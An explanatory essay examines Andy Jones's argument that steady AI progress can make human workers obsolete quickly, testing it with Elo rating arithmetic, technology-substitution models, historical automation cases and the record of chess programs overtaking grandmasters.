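# Does steady AI progress lead to sudden human obsolescence? The argument from chess, horses and past automation

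## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

"Horses" is a short essay by Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He gave it as a talk in the summer of 2025 and published it that December. It is the best-known recent statement of an argument about timing. The argument is that machines improve at a fairly even pace while people stay roughly where they are, so machines need little time, by human standards, to go from posing no threat to being far ahead. Jones gives three examples and expresses a worry, but does not attempt a formal model.

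In all three of Jones's examples, machines improve steadily and then suddenly match the horses or people doing the work. He says engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. They didn't displace horses for the first 120 years, but then about 90% of the horses disappeared within a generation. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years, and a grandmaster who could expect to win nine games in ten against a computer was losing nine in ten a decade later. The last example comes from Jones's own job, a large part of which had been answering technical questions from new colleagues. Claude took over most of those questions within about six months. These are round figures, and the steady trend he cites in the last example is spending on AI data centres, which measures investment in the systems rather than their ability.

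A reader's notes on the essay, *Step changes from steady progress*, warn that in practice people have only as much time left as AI takes to go from worse than humans to better. People assume they have about as long as the lead-up took, because they judge their safety margin during that long period, when nothing seems to be happening.

### The Elo rating

The points in the chess example are Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who designed them so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

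E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. An ordinary club player has a rating somewhere around 1500, the grandmaster title requires 2500, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014.

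By the same formula, an expected score of 0.9 corresponds to a lead of about 382 points, so a program that goes from losing nine games in ten against a grandmaster to winning nine in ten has to gain about 763 points. At Jones's rate of 50 points a year, that takes about fifteen years. This is somewhat longer than the ten he gives, but still well within one career.

### The argument in steps

Jones does not number his premises. Written out, they run like this:

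1. Machine ability at a task rises steadily, or faster than steadily.
2. Human ability at the same task barely changes over the same years.
3. The human range, meaning the span from a beginner to the best person alive, is narrow compared with the machines' rise.
4. Machines therefore cross the human range, or pass any particular person within it, in a short time.
5. This crossing time is shorter than the adjustment time, which is how long workers, firms or governments need to respond, for instance by retraining, reorganising or passing a law.
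6. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, employers stop paying people to do it.

The argument does not require progress to speed up. The change is quick because a smooth trend passes a fixed level, and the outcome then reverses for anyone at that level.

However, a narrow human range only means that machines cross it in a small share of their history, which can still be many years if progress is slow. If machines take two centuries to climb steadily from nothing to their present level, and the human range is a tenth of that climb, the crossing takes twenty years.

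The argument has a strong form and a moderate one. In the strong form, human abilities and timescales are negligible beside technological progress, so the gap between a novice and a champion is tiny compared with the machines' progress, and machines cross it almost too quickly for anyone to date. In the moderate form, the crossing may well take years, but fewer than the people affected need. Jones's talk fits the moderate form better, because he ends by hoping that people will get the two decades that horses got, though he doubts they will, and two decades is not a negligible time for humans.

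A single field in which machines spent thirty years among middling human performers would disprove the strong form as a general rule, but the moderate form would survive wherever adjustment took even longer. Anyone who defends the moderate form has to say whose adjustment they mean, because ten years is a long time for a firm choosing software but a short time for a fifty-year-old whose trade took ten years to learn.

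Most of the premises can be tested. Researchers can measure whether machine ability rises steadily, but they must choose a scale first, because a line that is straight in Elo points will be curved in some other unit. They can check whether human ability stays the same, and they can rate beginners, professionals and champions on the same scale as the machines to see how wide the human range is. The machines' short crossing of that range then follows by arithmetic, and researchers can observe it directly where the records are good enough. Comparing the crossing time with adjustment time also requires records of how long retraining or lawmaking took, which are harder to find.

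The claim that employers will drop people once machines are better or cheaper is also empirical, but it is about economics, so charts of machine ability can't show whether it is true. The argument also assumes, without stating it, that what happened with horses and chess will happen with AI. No one can check that assumption in advance, and past cases can only make it more or less likely. The word "negligible" in the strong form needs a number before that part of the claim can be tested.

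### A task and a job

The economic premise can easily shift from a claim about tasks to a claim about jobs. A task is a single piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as ploughing an acre, playing a game or answering a colleague's question. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, usually with some responsibility for how they fit together. Ratings and benchmarks measure performance at tasks, but wages and redundancies apply to jobs. Jones acknowledges that answering questions was only part of his job.

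Horses lost one kind of work to machines long before they became obsolete. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that 29 coaches ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830. By 1833, with the railway in direct competition, only one did, a drop as sudden as anything in Jones's talk. Yet the railways also increased the demand for horses by creating a great deal of local haulage to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The collapse came with the internal combustion engine, which, after decades of small improvements, could do nearly everything people had kept horses for.

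Even if machines overtake people quickly at one task, the argument applies to jobs only if they also overtake people at most of the other tasks that make up a job, and at the new tasks that appear along the way.

### Earlier versions

Others reached Jones's conclusion long before him, mostly by a different route. Alan Turing, the mathematician and computing pioneer, gave a version of it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He gave no rate of progress and no measure of the human range, so his claim that machines would cross it quickly was a hunch, though he was a very good judge of the subject.

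In a 1959 lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for sudden obsolescence. He reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that people would then no longer need to work. He made the argument more precise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, dates this essay to 1965 and credits it with the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

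Good's argument describes a tipping point in the strict sense, because progress past a certain level causes further progress. Jones's argument requires only steady progress and a fixed level of human ability. That makes it harder to dismiss, but it also supports a weaker conclusion, since steady progress does not have to overtake people in every field at once. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

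Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, compared workers to horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. He argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so labour's role in production would shrink as the horse's did when tractors came. Economists usually reply that displaced workers find other work, but Leontief answered that nobody could have promised this to a displaced horse. He granted that lower wages could keep people employed for a while, just as a farmer could have put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats. But the delay would be temporary, because tractors keep improving and horses need a minimum amount of food.

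His example of complete replacement was a telephone exchange that starts with perhaps 1,500 operators, needs fewer as automatic switchboards arrive, and has none after five or ten years. The operator's job consisted almost entirely of one task, so automating that task eliminated the job. In a newsletter article of the same year, he added that "horses don't vote," which he considered the great political difference between horses and people (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016).

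Leontief cared more about how completely machines would replace workers than how quickly. He allowed that growing service industries would offset the loss of work for a time, perhaps until they made up 60, 70 or even 90% of output, and he exempted creative imagination, which he thought machines could not replace. But his fear of chronically rising unemployment proved wrong. American unemployment stood above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, but as Conversable Economist points out, it had spent several later periods at 5.5% or lower by 2016, while income inequality grew. His mistake is evidence against inferring too quickly that better machines mean fewer jobs. It is weaker evidence against the comparison with horses, which concerns machines that can do all of a worker's useful tasks, because the computers of those decades could not.

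Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, pairs steady progress with sudden change almost as fully as Jones does. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that computer hardware had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. He predicted, largely from that trend, that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The change might then come "in the blink of an eye" from the human point of view. Before then, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a small and shrinking elite.

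But Vinge expected the change to be sudden because of Good's runaway, in which superhuman minds would drive further progress much faster than people could. He used the steady hardware curve only to estimate the date. He also described how the forecast might fail. If single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of the early 1990s could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. The curve might then level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work behind it. In that case, the argument's first premise, that machine ability keeps rising, would be false.

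In the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. Most people, he said, picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and the physicist Ed Witten far away at the other. On his own line, AI starts at zero, takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse and many more to reach a chimpanzee, then reaches the village idiot and passes Witten moments later. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said, according to Amara's transcript. He was less sure when this would happen. He cited a survey in which AI experts gave a median year of 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and added that nobody really knows.

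Bostrom had two reasons for expecting AI to pass the human level without stopping. The first is that computers have physical advantages over brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times, and a computer can be as large as a warehouse. This is a good reason to expect no ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how fast machines will pass it. The second is that brains of very different ability are built alike. Kanzi, an ape who mastered about 200 symbols, has basically the same kind of brain as the physicist Witten, and Bostrom thinks the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor are too few for complicated new machinery to have evolved between them. If their brains differ so little, those of any two people differ even less. But engineers may still take decades to match a change that evolution made with a few adjustments to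 the wiring, so people have to measure, task by task, how many years machines take to cross the human range.

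## How can steady progress produce a sudden reversal?

A chess program that gains the same number of rating points every year improves its results against the same person unevenly. For a long time it loses nearly every game. Then, within a few years, it goes from losing most games to winning most of them, and after that it wins nearly all.

To see why, write D for the machine's rating minus the person's. Suppose the person's rating stays fixed, the machine gains v points a year, and the two are equal in year t_0. Then D = v(t − t_0), and the Elo formula gives the machine's expected score in year t as

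E(t) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−v(t − t_0)/400))

This is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched letter S. For every point the person scores, the machine scores E/(1 − E) = 10^(D/400) points, so a gain of 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of their scores by ten, and a gain of 50 multiplies it by about 1.33. The ratio therefore grows by about a third every year. That growth adds only about a third of a point per hundred games when the machine scores one point for every hundred the person scores, but about seven points when they score equally.

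At 50 rating points a year, the whole passage looks like this:

| Years before or after equality | Rating gap | Machine's expected score in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 16 before | −800 | 1 |
| 12 before | −600 | 3 |
| 8 before | −400 | 9 |
| 4 before | −200 | 24 |
| Equal | 0 | 50 |
| 4 after | +200 | 76 |
| 8 after | +400 | 91 |
| 12 after | +600 | 97 |
| 16 after | +800 | 99 |

The machine gains 200 rating points every four years. Between 16 and 12 years before equality, that gain adds two points to its score over a hundred games, but in the last four years before equality, the same gain adds 26.

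Someone who only watched the machine play the grandmaster would have almost no warning in the early years. Sixteen years before equality, another year of progress raises the machine's expected score from 0.99 to 1.32 points in a hundred games, a difference too small to detect in a match of ordinary length. The grandmaster is so much stronger that the machine's early progress barely changes the score, but matches against weaker players would show steady improvement.

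### Does the swing take ten years?

Turning the formula round gives the lead that a player needs for a given score:

D = 400 × log10(E/(1 − E))

For a score of 90%, this gives the lead of 382 points mentioned earlier, so the machine must gain 763 points to go from scoring 10% to scoring 90%. That takes about 15 years at Jones's 50 points a year and about 25 years at 30 points a year. To do it in ten years, the machine would have to gain about 76 points a year.

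Jones's figure of ten years therefore does not follow from his own rate. At 50 points a year, a machine gains 500 points in ten years, which takes it from scoring 19% to scoring 81%. That is still a dramatic reversal. Jones may have been rounding, or programs may have improved faster than average in the decade he had in mind. The long-run trend does look fairly even. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

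The 763-point figure is approximate. It comes from the logistic form of the Elo formula, which the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* also uses. The official tables of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, use a slightly different curve, on which a 90% score needs a lead of 366 points. The full swing is then 732 points, which takes 14.6 years at 50 points a year. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in 836 real games where one player was rated exactly 400 points higher, that player scored only 88.2%. On those results, a 90% score needs a lead of more than 400 points, and the full swing takes over 16 years.

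Draws lengthen the swing further. A player who wins nine games in ten and draws the tenth scores 95%. Going from losing by that margin to winning by it takes 1,023 rating points, or about 20 years. Only FIDE's table shortens the swing, by less than a year.

### What sets the crossing time?

The chess calculation is one case of a general rule:

crossing time = width of the contested band / speed of progress

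The contested band is the stretch of ability over which the result is in real doubt. If people are improving too, the speed that counts is the machine's rate minus theirs. Anyone who quotes a crossing time has to choose where the band starts and ends, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Machine's score at start and end | Width in Elo points | Years at 30 a year | Years at 50 a year | Years at 76 a year |
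|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 382 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| 10% to 90% | 763 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 1% to 99% | 1,597 | 53 | 32 | 21 |

Two writers can honestly report crossings of eight years and 32 years for the same machine and the same rate of progress if they choose different end points, so the length of a crossing means little unless its end points are given.

The width of the contested band also depends on the unit used to measure it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, estimates that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware (Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*). If hardware were the only source of improvement, a swing of 763 points would need between 13 and 25 doublings, or roughly 7,000 to 45 million times as much computing power. The band is very wide when measured this way, but machines could cross it within a working life because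 computing power multiplied over the decades and the programs themselves improved.

### The same curve in market shares

Economists and engineers find the same S-shape when they plot how a new product takes over the market of an old one. The standard model comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, who fitted it to a wide variety of cases. If f is the new product's share of the market, then

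f/(1 − f) = e^(c(t − t_h))

where t_h is the year in which the new product reaches half the market, and c sets the pace. This is the Elo curve with market share in place of expected score. Fisher and Pry defined the takeover time as the time a new product needs to go from 10% of the market to 90%, which works out at about 4.4/c. Their end points are the same as those in Jones's chess example.

Takeover times vary widely. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) has a table of Fisher and Pry's cases that includes 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber, 42 for open-hearth steel replacing Bessemer steel, 19 for organic insecticides replacing inorganic ones, and 10.5 for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth.

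Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, fitted the curve to American cars and non-farm horses. Cars made up 1% of the combined total shortly after 1900, 50% in 1917 and nearly all by 1930. Those dates imply a takeover time of around 15 years, though the horse counts are rough and he used them as a stand-in for the number of horse-drawn vehicles.

However, a technology can lose market share without its output falling. If machines took 90% of a market while the market grew tenfold, people would still produce as much as they did at the start. Even when a new technology takes over quickly, the old one's output falls only if the total market grows too slowly to make up for the lost share.

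Nor does the curve reveal what drives the change. As Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996) explain in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, most models of this kind borrow from the study of epidemics. People who already use the product meet people who don't, and some of those meetings produce a new user, so the share grows at the rate

df/dt = b × f × (1 − f)

with b constant. Here adoption feeds on adoption. In the chess case nothing of the sort happens, since a program doesn't get stronger by having beaten someone, yet steady progress in Elo points produces a curve that satisfies exactly the same equation.

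Peterka derives the curve a third way, from costs. In his simplest model, producers who use the cheaper method have more money to reinvest, and c equals the difference in production cost per unit divided by the capital needed to add one unit of yearly output. If the new method saves $2 a unit and each unit of yearly capacity costs $10 to build, c is 0.2 and the takeover lasts 22 years. If it saves $4, the takeover lasts 11 years. The new method does not have to improve during those years. The speed at which cars displaced horses therefore depended partly on how fast people built and bought cars, and it doesn't measure how fast engines overtook horses in ability.

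Extrapolating from the early part of the curve is also risky. Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new product has a few per cent of the market, it will eventually take the whole market. Later modellers added a ceiling so that the product's share could level off below 100 per cent, but Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka note that forecasts from both versions tend to be too high.

### Why cost can move the date

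Chess results depend only on how well each side plays, but employers consider cost as well as quality. A sudden switch from people to machines can therefore come well before or well after the machines do the work as well as people.

Suppose a perfectly done piece of work is worth $100 to an employer, who pays a person $40 to do it and so gains $60. If a machine's work is worth only $80 but costs $5, the employer gains $75 by using the machine, and so switches even though the person does better work. If the machine's work is worth the full $100 but costs $70, the employer keeps the person until the machine's price falls below $40, perhaps years after the two became equal in quality. And if the machine's mistakes cut the value of its work to $50, the employer keeps the person even when the machine is free.

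A steady fall in price can thus cause a sudden switch without any change in what the machine can do. Predictions based on ability alone can therefore place the switch too early or too late.

### Many tasks, many people

The discussion so far covers one task and one level of human performance. Most jobs contain many tasks, and machines reach the human level on them at different times.

Suppose a forty-hour job consists of ten four-hour tasks, and a machine needs only a year to go from hopeless to clearly better than human workers at any one of them. In one scenario, it overtakes them on one task every two years, starting at the end of year 2. In another, it overtakes them on all ten tasks between year 9 and year 12.

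| End of year | Hours left for people, crossings spread out | Hours left for people, crossings bunched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 40 |
| 8 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 16 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The machine takes over each task equally quickly in both columns, but how suddenly the job disappears depends on how far apart the crossings are. When they are spread out, the machine's share of the hours takes 16 years to rise from 10% to 90%, even though each task changes hands within a year. When they are bunched, the job looks untouched for eight years and is gone four years later.

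The crossing-time rule also applies to the whole set of tasks. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, gives each task its own human threshold and lets AI capability grow exponentially. If the hardest task in a job requires R times the capability of the easiest, and capability grows at rate g, AI takes ln(R)/g years to get from the easiest to the hardest. A tenfold spread takes 3.3 years to cross if capability doubles every year, but about 126 years at the 20% a decade that Jones gives for engines. Having many different tasks therefore protects workers less when machines improve faster.

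Grace argued that if machines move through the human range gradually in many narrow skills, and at a different time in each, their general performance probably won't change much faster than the individual skills do. Her argument is sound for machines built for separate purposes. It is weaker for a single technology that improves at everything together, because that technology can pass human level in many skills at around the same time.

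The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). They contrast a "crashing wave", in which AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, with a "rising tide", in which success rates climb gradually on almost all tasks at once. They tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work, and people with experience of the relevant jobs judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits.

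Mertens and colleagues found gradual improvement. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models went from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the odds of success kept improving at that pace, a rise from 10% to 90% would take about 12 years, close to the chess figure. Success also fell gradually as tasks got longer, by only about seven percentage points for a tenfold increase in length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a decline about four times as steep on research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of work explains the difference, since most of METR's tasks have a definite right answer.

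But the average over thousands of tasks would change smoothly even if AI overtook people on each task overnight, as long as the dates differed. Each example was given to only five of the 41 models, too few to show how quickly AI overtook people on any one task. Mertens and colleagues infer that AI is less likely to catch individual workers by surprise. Their data support this for someone whose job mixes many kinds of text work, but much less for someone who spends all day on one kind.

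Average success rates were also fairly close across the fields studied, ranging from 50% in legal work to 69% in the text-based parts of installation and repair. At the rate of improvement on the ninety-minute tasks, a field at 50% would reach 69% in a little over two years. A worker who moved from one kind of text work to another would therefore gain little time. The study left out purely physical tasks, where the gaps may be much wider, and gave the models all the information they needed, which workplaces often don't.

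People differ in ability, just as tasks differ in difficulty. An ordinary club player rated 1500 is 1,382 points below Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, so a program that gains 50 points a year reaches Carlsen's level about 28 years after it reaches the club player's. If employers replaced workers one at a time, as the machine passed each of them, an occupation with that spread of ability would shrink over decades. Employers differ too. Those that pay higher wages gain more from switching, and small firms may find that fitting a new system into their work costs more than it saves. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* therefore treats the share of tasks that firms have automated as lagging behind the share that AI could do.

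This variety smooths the total change across an economy but does much less to smooth it for any one person. Each player still passes through their own contested band in about 15 years, however long the whole population takes. Statistics on an occupation can therefore show a gentle decline while the people in it go through abrupt changes, one after another.

### Threshold crossings and tipping points

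The chess case is a threshold crossing, in which a smooth trend passes a fixed level. People often call such a quick change a tipping point, but in the strict sense a tipping point is where a change starts to reinforce itself and becomes hard to undo, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

One way to tell whether a reversal involves a tipping point is to imagine that the machine stops improving just after it draws level. In chess, the score would stay near 50%, and if the program got worse, the grandmaster would start winning again. At a tipping point, the change would continue without further improvement in the machine. This could have happened with horses. As owners sold their animals, stables, farriers and feed merchants would have gone out of business, making the remaining horses harder to keep even if engines had never improved again. Jones's account doesn't depend on a tipping point.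 In it, engines kept improving until they were the better choice for most of the work horses did, and owners switched.

The epidemic model of adoption falls between the two. Each new user helps recruit others, so adoption feeds itself, but the equation has no threshold that the product must pass first, and any share above zero grows.

The difference between a threshold and a tipping point matters to anyone who wants to predict the change or slow it down. If there is only a threshold, the date depends on the gap and the rate of progress. A machine 800 rating points behind the champion and gaining 50 a year will draw level in 16 years, which can be predicted long before its results against the champion show any sign of it. Halving the rate of progress doubles the time the crossing takes, and slowing progress still helps when the crossing is half over. Past a strict tipping point, slowing the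 machines may achieve very little, because something other than their progress is by then driving the change.

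## What does the chess record show?

Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to the level of the best human player, but much less time to overtake any one player. Jones's example is about the shorter period, and games between people and machines show that it began earlier and lasted longer than he says.

| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | A chart with no stated source |
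| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | Games between home computers |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 | A small number of games against people |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2700 to 2900 | Estimates made afterwards |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Games between home computers |
| 2020 | Best program in July | 3558 | Games between home computers |
| 2024 | Stockfish 17 | about 3640 | Games between computers, on a different list |

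The early figures have the weakest support. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 800 from an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another unsourced chart puts a machine above 1000 by about 1950. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of the contest, gives a rating of 1600 in the heading of its chapter on 1957 to 1969.

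Deep Thought's rating rests on games against people. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen of Denmark, in regular tournament play. But Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counts only a few hundred notable games between people and machines under tournament conditions in forty years, with at most a dozen for any one version of a machine. The United States Chess Federation calls a rating provisional if it is based on 25 games or fewer.

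The Swedish Chess Computer Association has much more data, because it plays thousands of games between programs on standard computers. The rating of its top program rose about 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020, so Jones's figure of 50 a year fits the list well. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress. AI Impacts attributes part of it to the association's move to faster computers, which coincided with the arrival of a much stronger program, Rybka 3.

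The Swedish list covers home computers, which were once far behind the best machines. In the early 1980s, Belle, a machine with purpose-built circuits, and Cray Blitz, a program on a supercomputer, earned ratings above 2200. The best home computer on the 1984 list had a rating of 1631. That gap equals more than eleven years of progress at Jones's rate, but it had closed by about 2001. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, ran the program Fritz on a laptop that year to check Deep Blue's moves from 1997. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he recalls his shock that Fritz was playing better than Deep Blue had. Home computers were therefore catching up with the best machines as well as with people.

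### Forty-nine years in the human range

AI Impacts defines the human range in chess as the ratings from a beginner's 800 to the highest on record. Programs reached the bottom of this range by 1957 and exceeded the top in 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 passed Garry Kasparov's 2851, then the highest any person had reached. Programs therefore took about 49 years to cross the range.

Chess programs spent almost no time below the human range. The first program that could play a complete game, written in 1957 by Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM, already played like a beginner, if Moravec's figure is right. Programs spent 49 of the 63 years between 1957 and 2020 between novice and champion level. Bostrom describes nearly the opposite pattern, a long climb to the human range and a quick passage through it.

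The early ratings are uncertain, but they don't much change the length of the crossing. AI Impacts deliberately chose the chart that makes it shorter. Starting from the machine of about 1950 would add seven years, and starting in 1969 from Müller and Schaeffer's rating of 1600 would still leave 37 years. The first part alone, from beginner to master, took about 25 years.

In a blog post, *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), Regan measures the range of human skill in classes. Two players are a class apart if the stronger would score 75% against the weaker, which takes a gap of about 200 Elo points. He counts eleven classes from a young adult beginner, rated 600, to the world champion. A program gaining 50 points a year needs four years to cross each class and 44 years to cross all eleven. The strong form of the argument, in which human differences are negligible, therefore fails in chess.

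### Did grandmasters go from winning to losing in ten years?

Jones dates the start of his grandmaster's reversal to 2000 and the end to 2010, but the best-known matches look rather different:

| Year | Machine | Opponent | Machine's score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Kasparov | 0 out of 2 | 0 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2 out of 6 | 33 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 | 58 |
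| 2000 | Deep Junior | Nine players at Dortmund | 4.5 out of 9 | 50 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 50 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 50 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | 92 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 67 |

Deep Junior's result at Dortmund is hard to reconcile with Jones's date. If each of its grandmaster opponents had had an expected score of 90% against it, it would have reached half the points in fewer than one in a hundred such tournaments.

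Larger samples show the same pattern. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas collected slower games between leading programs and people rated 2700 or more. In *Man vs Machine* (2003), he found that the last seven matches and tournaments had all ended level, with neither side ahead in five years. He estimated that a decade earlier the top grandmasters had been about 300 points stronger than the best programs, enough to win a 100-game match 85 to 15.

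In the second part of his study, also published by ChessBase, Sonas used 742 games from the previous fifteen years. Computers' results against people had improved by roughly 30 rating points a year, but the latest gains came against players rated below 2550. Against stronger players, programs were doing no better than they had a few years before. Grandmasters ranked between 21st and 200th were scoring 35% to 40% against the programs, which implies that the programs were 70 to 110 points ahead of them.

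A top grandmaster could therefore expect to score 90% against programs only in years well before 2000. That score requires a lead of 382 rating points. If the lead was 300 points in 1993 and programs had been gaining 30 to 50 a year, it was 382 points in about 1990 or 1991.

The reversal was complete sometime between 2005 and 2010. Hydra, a cluster of 64 computers in Abu Dhabi, beat Adams in June 2005, when he was ranked seventh in the world. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a match from the same year in which machines beat titled players 14.5 to 1.5. Kramnik did better in 2006, but he thinks people had no chance by around 2010. For top grandmasters, the reversal took about 15 to 20 years. Jones gives roughly the right end date, but the reversal started about ten years earlier than he says.

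Kasparov's defeat in 1997 was a much less clear turning point than its fame suggests. He had won the first match, and IBM's engineers then improved the program and hired more grandmasters to advise them, according to IBM's paper *Deep Blue*. Six games are weak evidence of which side was stronger, and Kramnik remains convinced that Kasparov was still the better player. Regan, who used a later program to judge the quality of the moves, rates Deep Blue's play in the rematch at 2850 and Kasparov's at only 2585, far below Kasparov's official rating. The margins of error on these estimates are about 200 points or more either way.

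One player did go from winning every game in a match against a computer to losing every game in another five years later. David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when Chess 4.7 took only 1.5 points from him in a six-game match. He beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984, then lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989. His case shows how abrupt the change could be for one person, but it is an unusually favourable example for Jones, since Deep Thought was far stronger than most machines of its time and Levy may have been past his best.

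### Could people see it coming?

Several people who knew chess well misjudged how soon machines would overtake the best human players. In a 1989 interview, translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!" In 1990, the chess programmer Hans Berliner and his colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search alone, without more chess knowledge, would not produce a program of world-championship strength in the foreseeable future. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In October 2003, Sonas saw no sign that machines would pull ahead, and thought humans and machines might still be level in 2013. Hydra beat Adams 20 months later.

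Simple extrapolation would have worked better. Deep Thought was rated 2552 in 1988. If machines had gained 30 to 50 points a year, they would have passed Kasparov's eventual peak of 2851 between 1994 and 1998.

Other forecasts were far too optimistic. The computer scientist John McCarthy told Levy in 1968 that a program would beat him within ten years, but it took about twenty. Deep Thought's designers predicted that a successor with a deeper search would reach a rating of 3400, and Deep Blue fell well short of that. Forecasters erred in both directions, though the people who doubted the machines in 1989 and 2003 did so just before the results turned in the machines' favor.

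### Why ratings from computer games may mislead

An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to other players in the same pool. If the Swedish association added 200 points to every program on its list, the predicted results would be the same. Aligning its ratings with human ones requires games between people and programs, and there have been few of those. The 2006 crossing date is therefore based on comparing ratings from two different pools. Still, a 100-point error in aligning the scales would move the date by only about two years, which is small compared with the 49 years the crossing took.

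Computer and human rating scales may differ in the size of a point as well as in their starting level. Programs that choose moves in much the same way share blind spots, so one that looks slightly further ahead may beat another repeatedly without having gained as much against people. According to Sonas, the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2600 to 2800 between 1999 and 2003, yet programs made no measurable progress against human players rated above 2550 in the last years of that period.

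Strong players had also learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. Programs of the 1990s calculated short sequences of moves brilliantly but planned badly for the long term. Müller and Schaeffer describe how players closed the position with pawns, avoided complications, and waited for the program to weaken its own side. Extra calculating speed helped programs little in such positions.

This defence didn't last. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reports that programmers were learning to counter it by the time of the Adams match. Fritz's makers had added more chess knowledge so that it would move its pieces to useful squares in quiet positions, even at some risk to its results against rival programs. The top players' few years of level results may therefore reflect a temporary advantage in experience, which hid some of the machines' progress and made their eventual lead look more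 sudden.

At the top of the rating scale, games against people can no longer measure progress. Regan points out that if a 2800-rated player draws one game in 50 and loses the rest, the program's rating against people cannot exceed 3600. Detecting improvement beyond that would take hundreds of games, almost all of which the human would lose.

### Five decades and one decade on the same curve

The chess record gives at least five different crossing times:

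| Start | End | Approximate dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's level | Highest human rating | 1957 to 2006 | 49 |
| Master's level | Highest human rating | early 1980s to 2006 | about 25 |
| First tournament win over a grandmaster | Highest human rating | 1988 to 2006 | 18 |
| Scoring 10% against top grandmasters | Scoring 90% against them | about 1990 to 2005–2010 | 15 to 20 |
| A drawn match with the world champion | People have no chance | 2002 to about 2010 | 8 |

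Kramnik says the period in which people and machines were close in strength lasted "maybe 10 to 15 years." These are all fair descriptions of the same history. AI Impacts measured how long machines took to pass through the whole range of human skill, while Jones describes what happened to one grandmaster near the top of that range.

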